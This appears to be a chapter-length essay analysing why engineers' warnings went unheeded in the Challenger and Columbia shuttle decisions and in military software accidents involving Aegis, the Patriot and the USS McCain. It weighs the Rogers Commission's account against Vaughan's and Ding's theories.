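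In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Gas got past the first rubber ring in two of the joints between cases. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, said the grease behind the ring was black "just like coal". Thiokol then squeezed rings between metal plates and drew the plates apart to simulate how the joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. In a real ignition the joint had to seal within about six tenths of a second.

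That June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed. Erosion had removed 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The second ring had held but was eroded too. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a joint between cases, it was "a jump ball" whether the joint would hold, and failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a team to work only on this problem. Thiokol set one up in August, but in October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened his progress report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work.

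Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded to the April damage with a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, explained to the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." The system then listed the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a clerical error. He said that because of it, the constraint never came up in the reviews for Challenger.

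### The night of 27 January

The forecast was about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard this in the early afternoon and had until evening to prepare. At 8:45 pm Florida time, a telephone conference began among 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the launch site at Kennedy Space Center.

Boisjoly argued that cold, hard rubber would move into the gap too slowly, like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature in the flight record.

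George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that the shuttle had flown 24 times with no temperature limit on the joints, and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. He reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" though he thought only the people in the room at Kennedy had heard it.

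Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with a sketch and photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed among themselves to recommend a launch. When they rejoined the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The Marshall managers had not heard the discussion in Utah and did not know that the engineers still objected.

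At Kennedy, Thiokol's representative Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay. Around 11:30 pm, Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. They told him that rough seas might keep the recovery ships from reaching the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off the next morning. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the flame reached the main fuel tank.

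### The Commission's reading

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed for two reasons. Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Marshall's managers had then kept the dispute to themselves, which the Commission saw as part of a habit of containing serious problems instead of reporting them. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known.

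The Commission also concluded that, in the years before the launch, NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing damage because they "got away with it last time". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate of solid rockets to a little below 1 in 100. NASA lost its second shuttle on the programme's 113th mission, so the engineers' figure was about right.

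Engineers also disagreed with each other about the risk. For the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, while the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA also distrusted this kind of calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything".

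Feynman was particularly scathing about NASA's claim of a "safety factor of three", which it based on gas having burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack.

### Vaughan's reading

Vaughan at first shared roughly the Commission's view. She was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and the Commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published for the fortieth anniversary. In the archives she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. She also concluded that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers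 used.

The launch constraint shows how that could happen. Mulloy testified that it obliged him to "address" the problem at each review, by showing whether the latest damage was still within what earlier flights and tests had covered. To an outsider, "launch constraint" sounds like an order not to launch, and waiving it six times sounds reckless. Rogers said that the word "address" always confused him, and asked if it meant "think about it".

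Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) attributes the launch to three processes that worked together. The best known is the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of an anomaly as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. Before the 1984 calculation, for example, any burning of a ring meant that the joint was not working as designed. Afterwards, the analysis predicted burning of up to 0.090 inches, so the next burnt ring seemed to confirm that engineers understood the joint. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of another shuttle, adopts Vaughan's theory and compares NASA's "experience base" to an elastic waistband. The engineers took part too; Boisjoly told the Commission that some of the bench tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

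The second process is *production pressure*. In Vaughan's account, it mostly shaped what people considered reasonable, long before anyone weighed the schedule against the risk to lives. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of erosion so far. They urged faster work on a repair but concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. Ebeling came to think Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. When asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." He had told the other members of the seal team.

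*Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep knowledge from those who decide, without anyone hiding it. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall stated that low temperature had made a leak past the first ring more likely. By the time the analysis reached the top-level review two weeks later, it was a single chart that called the risk acceptable and left out temperature. A review of the whole shuttle has little time for each part, so at every level someone shortened the material. Aldrich described another gap. Marshall had ordered new rocket casings to test a better joint, which would have told him that something was wrong, but the money went directly between Marshall and headquarters and the order never crossed his desk. (AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of the book, speaks of "a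 tendency toward secrecy within silos". That makes it sound as if people were guarding information, which is nearly the opposite of Vaughan's point.)

### Where the readings conflict

The two accounts agree more than their reputations suggest. The Commission itself described how NASA and Thiokol kept increasing the damage they would accept. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows the gun may fire, whereas NASA's managers judged each flight to be safe. But Feynman also wrote that officials "fooled themselves", which is close to Vaughan's view.

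They do disagree about whether Marshall's managers followed the rules. Mulloy argued in his defence that the launch broke no written criterion, that Thiokol had signed its approval, and that his level of management was entitled to settle the matter. On the launch constraint, the Commission has the stronger case, because NASA required in writing that constraints go up to Aldrich's level, and this one did not. The telephone conference is harder to judge. Aldrich testified that managers had to report critical problems to him, but by 11 pm Mulloy and Reinartz believed they no longer had one.

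The Commission and Vaughan also disagree about why Thiokol's managers changed their minds. The Commission says they wanted to please a customer, while Vaughan says they lacked the data to persuade people who expected numbers. Lund's testimony supports both explanations. He said that he had never heard such comments from Marshall before, and that Thiokol, which normally had to prove that its motor was ready, found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail. Mason said the comments had made little difference to him. Thiokol did have reason to worry about its contract, because Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might give the work to a competitor. Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol makes it hard to believe that he was knowingly gambling with the crew's lives, but it also left the decision to the company that had the most to lose by annoying him.

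Telling Aldrich would have been less certain to stop the launch than the Commission suggests. The officials who said they would have stopped it were speaking after seven people had died. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, did hear about the dispute in time. At 5 am on launch day, Mulloy and Reinartz told him that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had resolved it. Lucas testified that he knew some people at Thiokol had at first recommended not launching below 53°F. Mulloy and Reinartz showed him the signed approval, and he raised no objection and told nobody else. Aldrich might well have received the same summary and reacted in the same way. He would probably have stopped the launch only if someone had told him that the engineers still disagreed, and Mulloy and Reinartz did not know that the engineers in Utah still did.

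Vaughan's theory fits Boisjoly and Ebeling poorly, because by the summer of 1985 they plainly did not regard the damage as normal. But it explains why their alarm sounded unreasonable to people who had signed off on the same kind of damage many times. In the terms used for Dhahran and the DC-10, managers at Thiokol and Marshall heard the warning and overruled it, and nobody delivered it to Aldrich or Moore. Vaughan's reading doesn't change that classification, but it makes it less likely that replacing Mulloy or Mason with somebody more scrupulous would have been enough to prevent the launch.

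### Was the warning good enough?

Thiokol's warning included a specific limit, 53°F, whereas the Army's message about the Patriot included no number. But 53°F was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and nobody had calculated that the joint would fail below it. Mulloy could reasonably ask why a joint that had worked at 53°F would be dangerous at 50°F. McDonald thought a limit of 40°F would have been harder to dismiss, because he understood the motor to be qualified only down to that temperature. He told the Commission that he could see why NASA might challenge the 53°F limit but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even after several hours in air at a hundred below zero.

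The flight records contained better evidence that nobody used. That night the participants compared only the seven flights on which rings had suffered damage, which took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission also included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is only about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the results, but anyone with the list of temperatures could have calculated it in a few minutes.

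In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did the analysis properly, using the 23 earlier launches for which data existed. They fitted a logistic regression, in which the probability p of damage depends on the temperature t through

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βt

and the data determine α and β. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. Combining this with the chance that damage would lead to a complete failure, they estimated at least a 13 percent probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the joints were at 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. Cherry's *Challenger*, a university teaching sheet, reprints their introduction, in which they ask what would have counted as proof that it was unsafe to launch. Their answer is that it could only have been a probability.

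The estimate extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, so the exact figure is not very reliable. But even a rough 13 percent is about thirteen times the risk from *all* causes estimated by the engineers Feynman cited, and thousands of times management's figure. At that risk, Challenger might still have had as much as a seven in eight chance of surviving its launch. If it had survived, NASA would have had a successful flight at 31°F in its records, and Boisjoly would have found it even harder to get a hearing the next time. Experiments on near misses, discussed later, test this effect directly. Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail, and Feynman pointed out to him at the hearings that five of them didn't.

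Edward Tufte, who writes about data display, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* summarises his complaint that the charts listed O-ring damage by launch date instead of temperature, the important variable. When Tufte redrew the data with temperature along the bottom, the danger of a cold launch became obvious. Textbooks have taken up the lesson. LibreTexts' *Data Visualization*, for example, repeats his argument that the engineers could have been far more persuasive if they had displayed all the data properly.

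Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) objected that Tufte's graph used temperatures the engineers did not have that night, and mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. They also thought Tufte had measured the wrong thing by combining every kind of damage into one score. The engineers feared gas blowing past a ring before it sealed, which is different from gas burning the surface of a ring that has already sealed.

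This last objection is stronger than it may look. In the Commission's table of flights, gas had got past a ring in the joints between cases on only two flights, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. A graph of two points would not have convinced Mulloy. Boisjoly's strongest evidence was that the soot from the colder flight was blacker and spread much further around the joint. He had photographs of it, which he showed to his own managers during the break. The bench test also suggested that the rings sealed less well in the cold. But rings in that test had lost contact at 75°F too, for four times as long as an ignition lasts, yet shuttles had flown safely at that temperature.

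Tufte is right that a better display of the whole record would have helped, but he probably shouldn't have expected it from people who had one afternoon to prepare. It would have been fairer to expect it during the previous year, because Thiokol had linked cold to leaks by February 1985. The Rogers Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA ever analysed the flight history for a connection between the two. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers had put off collecting better temperature data partly because they thought Florida was unlikely to be that cold again.

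### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

The shuttle's original design did not allow for foam strikes or burnt O-rings. But foam damaged the heat-resistant tiles so often that NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank struck one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones of its kind and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

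Engineers at several NASA centres saw the film of the strike the day after launch and were worried. Some of them asked the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Shuttle managers cancelled the request and apologised to the Defense Department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". They told the team assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain how. The team could hardly prove that the wing was badly damaged without pictures of it. It reported that its computer analysis was incomplete and uncertain, but another manager reduced its presentation to a short spoken summary for the people running the mission and left out the uncertainty.

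The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In both, managers relied on earlier reviews that had declared a known problem acceptable, and asked engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers' best argument in each case was that the event was outside all previous experience, but managers gave this little weight because it was not quantitative. NASA had changed its organisation after Challenger, but later managers had undone many of the changes.

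The two cases also differed. Thiokol had one evening, while the engineers worried about Columbia had two weeks and could talk freely among themselves. This suggests that haste was not the main problem in 1986. The Board also found no increasingly urgent memos about foam like those Boisjoly and Ebeling had written about the seals. Hardly anyone seems to have dissented before Columbia's launch, which makes that period a purer example of normalized deviance than Challenger.

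After the Board published its report, Vaughan went to a NASA luncheon in Washington, nervous about how people there felt about her book. She told Columbia Magazine that several thanked her, and that one woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again." Vaughan still holds that Challenger was a mistake rather than a crime, and that organisations produce such mistakes systematically. The Columbia accident is better evidence for this than the Board's agreement, which isn't independent because Vaughan worked on its investigation. She had published her explanation of Challenger seven years before the accident, and it described in some detail how NASA would come to ignore the foam.

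## Comparing weapons systems: Aegis, Patriot and the USS McCain

Vaughan traced the decision to launch Challenger back through years of choices about a single joint. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) looks for the origins of military accidents even earlier, in how the armed forces order and build software. He argues that procurement officials and contractors often make a crew's fatal mistake likely years in advance, by deciding what the software should do without properly consulting the people who will use it.

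### Ding's theory and its rivals

American military software has typically been built through *waterfall development*. The project office fixes the requirements, then a contractor designs the system, writes the code and tests it. Users get a say only near the end. Ding thinks this leads to accidents in three ways. Crews get displays and controls that are hard to use. Developers miss dangers they would have noticed if they had known how crews would behave, as with the Patriot's clock before Dhahran. And when users do find a danger during the final tests, reworking the design costs too much, so the system goes into service anyway.

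An early control panel for the Patriot is an example of the last problem. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who tested the panel with users, told Ding that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army gave soldiers the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding thinks this matters more for software than for hardware, because software fails in ways that depend on what people do with it. An ordinary fridge stops working if its gas leaks out, but a smart fridge can also stop working because its owner bought a new router.

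Ding tests his theory against two older ones. One is the theory of *normal accidents*, which Perrow illustrated with Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact unexpectedly, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble spreads fast. Tight coupling requires firm central control, but complexity requires letting people on the spot use their own judgment, and an organisation can't fully do both. Ding's example is a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. Someone had loaded data from a training tape at the same moment as a brief circuit fault.

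Supporters of the theory of *high-reliability organisations* are more hopeful. They have studied American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, whose crews run dangerous technology with very good safety records. They credit experienced operators, a habit of learning from failures, and a willingness to hand a problem to whoever knows most about it, even outside the usual procedure.

The theories lead to different expectations about what investigators should find after an accident:

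| Theory | What sets off the accident | When the important decisions happen | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | An unexpected interaction between parts | During design and later operation | The military organisation running the system |
| High-reliability organisations | A mistake that operators fail to contain | After the system enters service | The military organisation running the system |
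| Ding's theory | A foreseeable problem that nobody fixed | While officials set the requirements, often a decade or more earlier | Procurement officials and contractors |

Ding traces the decisions behind three accidents and one success to see which theory fits them. He deliberately chose accidents that other scholars had explained with the rival theories. He used official documents and also interviews with people who had built and tested the systems, because military officers usually staff official inquiries and tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials.

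Ding looks for two kinds of evidence. The first is a known fault that came from the way contractors developed the software, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been fixed by training. Such a fault would be hard to explain with either rival theory. The second is any sign that poor development made a system complex, or made it hard for a good crew to run safely. This test is rather generous to Ding, because evidence for a rival theory can also count as evidence for his own.

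### Aegis and the altitude display

In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe was a systems engineer at RCA, the company building Aegis, the radar and missile system for the US Navy's new cruisers. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. Jaffe wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so that the crew could see at once whether it was climbing or descending. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it, but he lost the argument.

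Jaffe concedes that some of his managers' objections were valid. There was little room on the display, more information might overload the crew, and the shape of the radar beam made the rate of change hard to calculate accurately. His supervisor's final argument was that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator. Under the waterfall process, RCA sent the Navy a software specification, and the Navy came back for one meeting of a few hours. According to Jaffe, the officers who commented for the Navy were senior project staff who had never operated such systems.

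On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Cox (2018), a Navy historian, writes in *The Fog of War* that its captain, Will Rogers, had followed the boats into Iranian waters against standing orders after they fired near his helicopter. Iran Air Flight 655 then took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used, and flew towards the ship. The crew picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. They sent ten radio warnings on two distress frequencies and got no reply. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but the ship's own radar data showed that it was climbing. Rogers fired two missiles, and all 290 people on the plane died.

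The main Aegis screen did not show speed or altitude, so an officer had to call them up on a smaller one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the officer then had to compare readings taken at different moments, in the middle of a battle. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry's findings that Aegis had "performed as designed" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). He also asked the Navy to look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large display, close to what Jaffe had wanted more than a decade earlier. When the findings came out, the Secretary of Defense promised changes to the displays, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied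 to U.S. Errors* reported.

It is unclear whether Jaffe's indicator would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude mistake was decisive, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and he thought an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He was defending a captain and a navy, and he had wrongly told the press that the Vincennes was in international waters, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. But Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, did use the altitude. He saw on his own radar that the aircraft was steadily climbing and giving off no signals typical of a fighter, and judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, with their better radar, could see this too, so he didn't tell them.

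Whether the indicator would have helped also depends on why the crew thought the plane was descending, and there are at least three explanations. An operator may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the plane for a shrinking altitude, which a clear "ascending" on the screen would probably have corrected. The crew may have expected an attack and seen what they expected. Steve Philipson gave a third explanation in *RISKS 8.75* (1989), an issue of the RISKS Digest, an online forum about computer failures. He recalled from the declassified inquiry that a single junior officer had misread a display that showed the right altitude, and that others then repeated his reports without checking. Philipson still thought a less ambiguous display would make such errors less likely, but the officer could presumably have misread a word too.

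The third explanation most weakens the case for the indicator. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was at first 4474. The computer then matched the airliner to a track from the Sides and changed its number to 4131. It gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Jaffe's indicator would also have shown 4474 as descending, making it seem even more certain that the airliner was descending.

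Ding replies that Aegis should have alerted the crew when it changed a track number, and that better development would have fixed this. That seems fair, and it supports his view that the crew's mistakes started with the design. But Jaffe had warned about something else. He also asked only for a useful feature, and did not predict that the Navy would shoot down an airliner without it. Ding relies on what Jaffe remembered in a 2023 interview and cites no document from the 1970s. In this account, managers at RCA heard the warning and overruled it. The sailors who would use the display seem never to have learned that there was a choice.

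Firmer evidence about how the Navy tested Aegis comes from interviews that government auditors carried out before the accident, between September 1987 and March 1988. In a report that appeared three weeks after the shootdown, the auditors found that threats in the tests came from a predictable area and that other aircraft left just before a test attack began. Crews could therefore work out roughly where and when the attack would come. The crew of the Vincennes had no such help in telling attackers from bystanders.

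The official investigation paid little attention to any of this. Ding counted over 70 references to Captain Rogers in its 153-page report and none to RCA.

### Hawley's warnings about the Patriot

Jaffe had to rely on his memory of an argument, but John Hawley wrote his warning down. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts more than 35 years of work on how soldiers use the Patriot. Hawley had been an air defence officer before he became an engineering psychologist.

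In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The software for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, hitting the occasional wrong target would have been acceptable. The Patriot worked lower down, where the sky was more crowded and it was much easier to misidentify a target.

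Hawley worked on studies of how to use the Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies advised against it because the software was *brittle*, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army's first instructions told crews not to use automatic mode, as the studies had recommended, so this warning seems to have worked.

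In the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds flew too fast for people to approve each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was delighted with the results, although the evidence that Patriots had destroyed many warheads was weak. Hawley heard several accounts of the automatic mode almost leading to an attack on friendly aircraft.

In 1992, while working on another air defence project, he read the research on automation and became convinced that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on automatic mode. He raised this several times with the people developing the Patriot and its training, and "got nowhere". He also wrote a paper applying the research to air defence. The project ended late that year and he moved on to other work. The Army later shortened the training for Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

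During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It shot the plane down on 23 March, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without hurting anyone.

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted to check targets again before anything was fired, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, his order had the effect of an order to fire. The Patriot's missile flew towards a target that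 did not exist, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. The commanders had added a sensible precaution without making sure everyone understood how it worked with the automatic mode.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how soldiers could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory carried out a review and concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, prepared its crews badly, and failed to see that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. When Hawley gave his old paper to the officer who had led the Army's own inquiry, a specialist on the investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened".

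That specialist read the paper after the shootdowns, when a general caution could easily look like a forecast. Hawley criticises the Army's inquiry for *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known, because it recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters. His own remark that the shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen" may reflect the same bias. He admits that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how often. The paper was not published until 2005, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how specific the 1992 version was.

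But some warnings were more specific. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that tests had already shown the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Nobody had corrected the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a proper repair.

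Developers heard Hawley's 1992 warning and set it aside. He doesn't say that it reached the commanders who decided how to use the Patriot, so part of the failure may have been that they never received it. The commanders could not have given up automatic mode, since they needed it against ballistic missiles, but they had eleven years to train crews to question it. That would have been far easier than redesigning the weapon.

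Ding and Hawley give different figures for how often the Patriot went wrong in 2003. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, and Hawley counts two in 11, or 18 percent. Neither explains his total, but the difference is probably whether they count an F-16's attack on a Patriot battery. By the Defense Science Board's figures, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly planes, which makes two incidents in 11 engagements. Adding the F-16's attack makes three in 12. Hawley's count is the better measure of how often the Patriot fired at the wrong target, since it didn't fire in the F-16 incident.

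Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 of the coalition's 41,000 or so flights, so neither percentage is the risk that a pilot faced. The board argued that with so many flights and some 60 batteries, even a very rare error could kill somebody. It also judged that the Patriots had stopped at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles, and probably all nine. An operator who had watched the system perform that well would have had some reason to trust it.

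### The touch screens on the USS McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned sharply to the left near Singapore and collided with an oil tanker. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died. About a year earlier, technicians had replaced its traditional steering controls with touch screens, which were supposed to save money by letting fewer sailors steer. In a ProPublica investigation that the shipping site gCaptain reprinted, the sailor at the helm recalled that he did not understand many functions on the screen. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, who had 19 years in the Navy, did not fully understand the system either.

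Sanchez had got used to running the steering system in backup mode, partly on the advice of two other captains. Backup mode removed some built-in safeguards and let crew members at different stations take over the steering. On the night of the collision, the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

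The Navy employs human-factors engineers, but nobody consulted them when it modernised the steering system, so they had no chance to warn against the design. This is the clearest case so far of designers not being asked. Replacing mechanical throttles with touch screens went against their design principles and Defense Department standards. The standards show what the engineers would probably have objected to, but they are weaker evidence than Applegate's memo about the DC-10, because preferring physical throttles is not the same as predicting a collision.

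The sailors had discovered the problems themselves and regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy's own review, quoted in a U.S. Naval Institute article, described one steering display as "so dense that it was unusable". By March 2017 the ship's engineers were calling the system "unstable", according to the ProPublica investigation, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Is poor software design/testing the REAL cause of the USS McCain crash?* (2019).

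After the collision the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it decided to put physical throttles back, as USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, the Navy's chief engineer, also wanted the screens to look alike across ships of the same class, so that sailors would not have to hunt for the ship's heading on each one. Ding sees no evidence that users will have a part in the redesign, though they clearly influenced the decision to undertake it.

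ProPublica's *Disaster in the Pacific* says that the Navy blamed the crew when its own flawed technology had set the ship up for disaster. The Safety Board's wording is more careful and leaves room for other causes. The board also found that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued, and several investigations found that they had too little training on the system. Tired, undertrained sailors might have made a serious mistake even with good controls, but the poor controls gave them more ways to make one.

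### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift

Ding's fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The US Air Force planned the arrivals and departures with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which works in short cycles and changes the software after each round of user comments. Kessel Run had taken over from a conventional project, awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006, that had barely involved users even after a decade.

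The planning tool began to fail because the evacuation involved more flights than it could handle. Within 12 hours Kessel Run's programmers had added computing power and made the display more compact. They tested the changes on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led the unit at the time, told Ding that such a quick repair would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product.

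The Patriot's correction took 15 days to reach Dhahran, but Kessel Run's software was easier to update. It was planning software, which programmers can change over a network without shutting down a weapon during missile attacks.

Ding points out that this was a single mission and that less was at stake. The worst outcome he describes is a plane that takes off without a tanker to refuel it and has to land in a country that won't accept its passengers. Much of his evidence also comes from Kessel Run's staff and from Air Force publications, and both the staff and the Air Force had every reason to celebrate the project. The software also failed under load. The case shows that a team in close contact with its users can repair a fault quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether such a team would have kept the automatic mode out of the Patriot.

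### How far the cases support the theory

The four cases are three waterfall projects that failed and one project that used short cycles and succeeded. To show that the waterfall causes accidents, Ding would also need to look at waterfall systems that worked well and quickly updated systems that failed. Since the waterfall was the Pentagon's normal way of buying software, it would turn up in the history of most military software accidents even if it were harmless. Perrow's complaint about accident inquiries applies here too.

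In two of the cases, some of the most important decisions came long after development had finished. The Army's first instructions kept the Patriot out of automatic mode, but the Army dropped that policy after seven years of service. Cox records that the Secretary of Defense sent the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, into the Gulf over the objection of the Navy's most senior officer. No Aegis cruiser had operated in such confined waters before, and Crowe acknowledged that operating close to an airfield on land could severely reduce the system's advantages. Better development might have produced weapons that could handle these uses, but people still chose to use them outside the conditions they suited.

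Hawley is Ding's best source on the Patriot, and he does blame what he calls the "irreversible waterfall". But he also calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and says that Patriot units fall short of the standard for high-reliability organisations. He seems to see no conflict between the three explanations. Most of his criticism concerns the Army's training and its misplaced trust in the machine, which fits the high-reliability theory at least as well as Ding's. Ding replies that even a better crew would have had very little time or information to overrule the Patriot. This is persuasive for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had about a minute to act. It is less persuasive for the F/A-18, because a battalion officer who knew the batteries were in automatic mode would not have given the order.

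Another difficulty in using Ding's work to explain why designers' warnings fail is that much of his evidence is about knowledge that should have gone from operators to designers. The McCain's sailors knew that the touch screens were bad, and pilots over Iraq knew that Patriot radars kept locking on to them. Even Jaffe matters to Ding largely because he had used such systems in a war. Designers' knowledge is central only in Jaffe's argument with his managers, Hawley's warnings and the Navy's neglect of its human-factors engineers.

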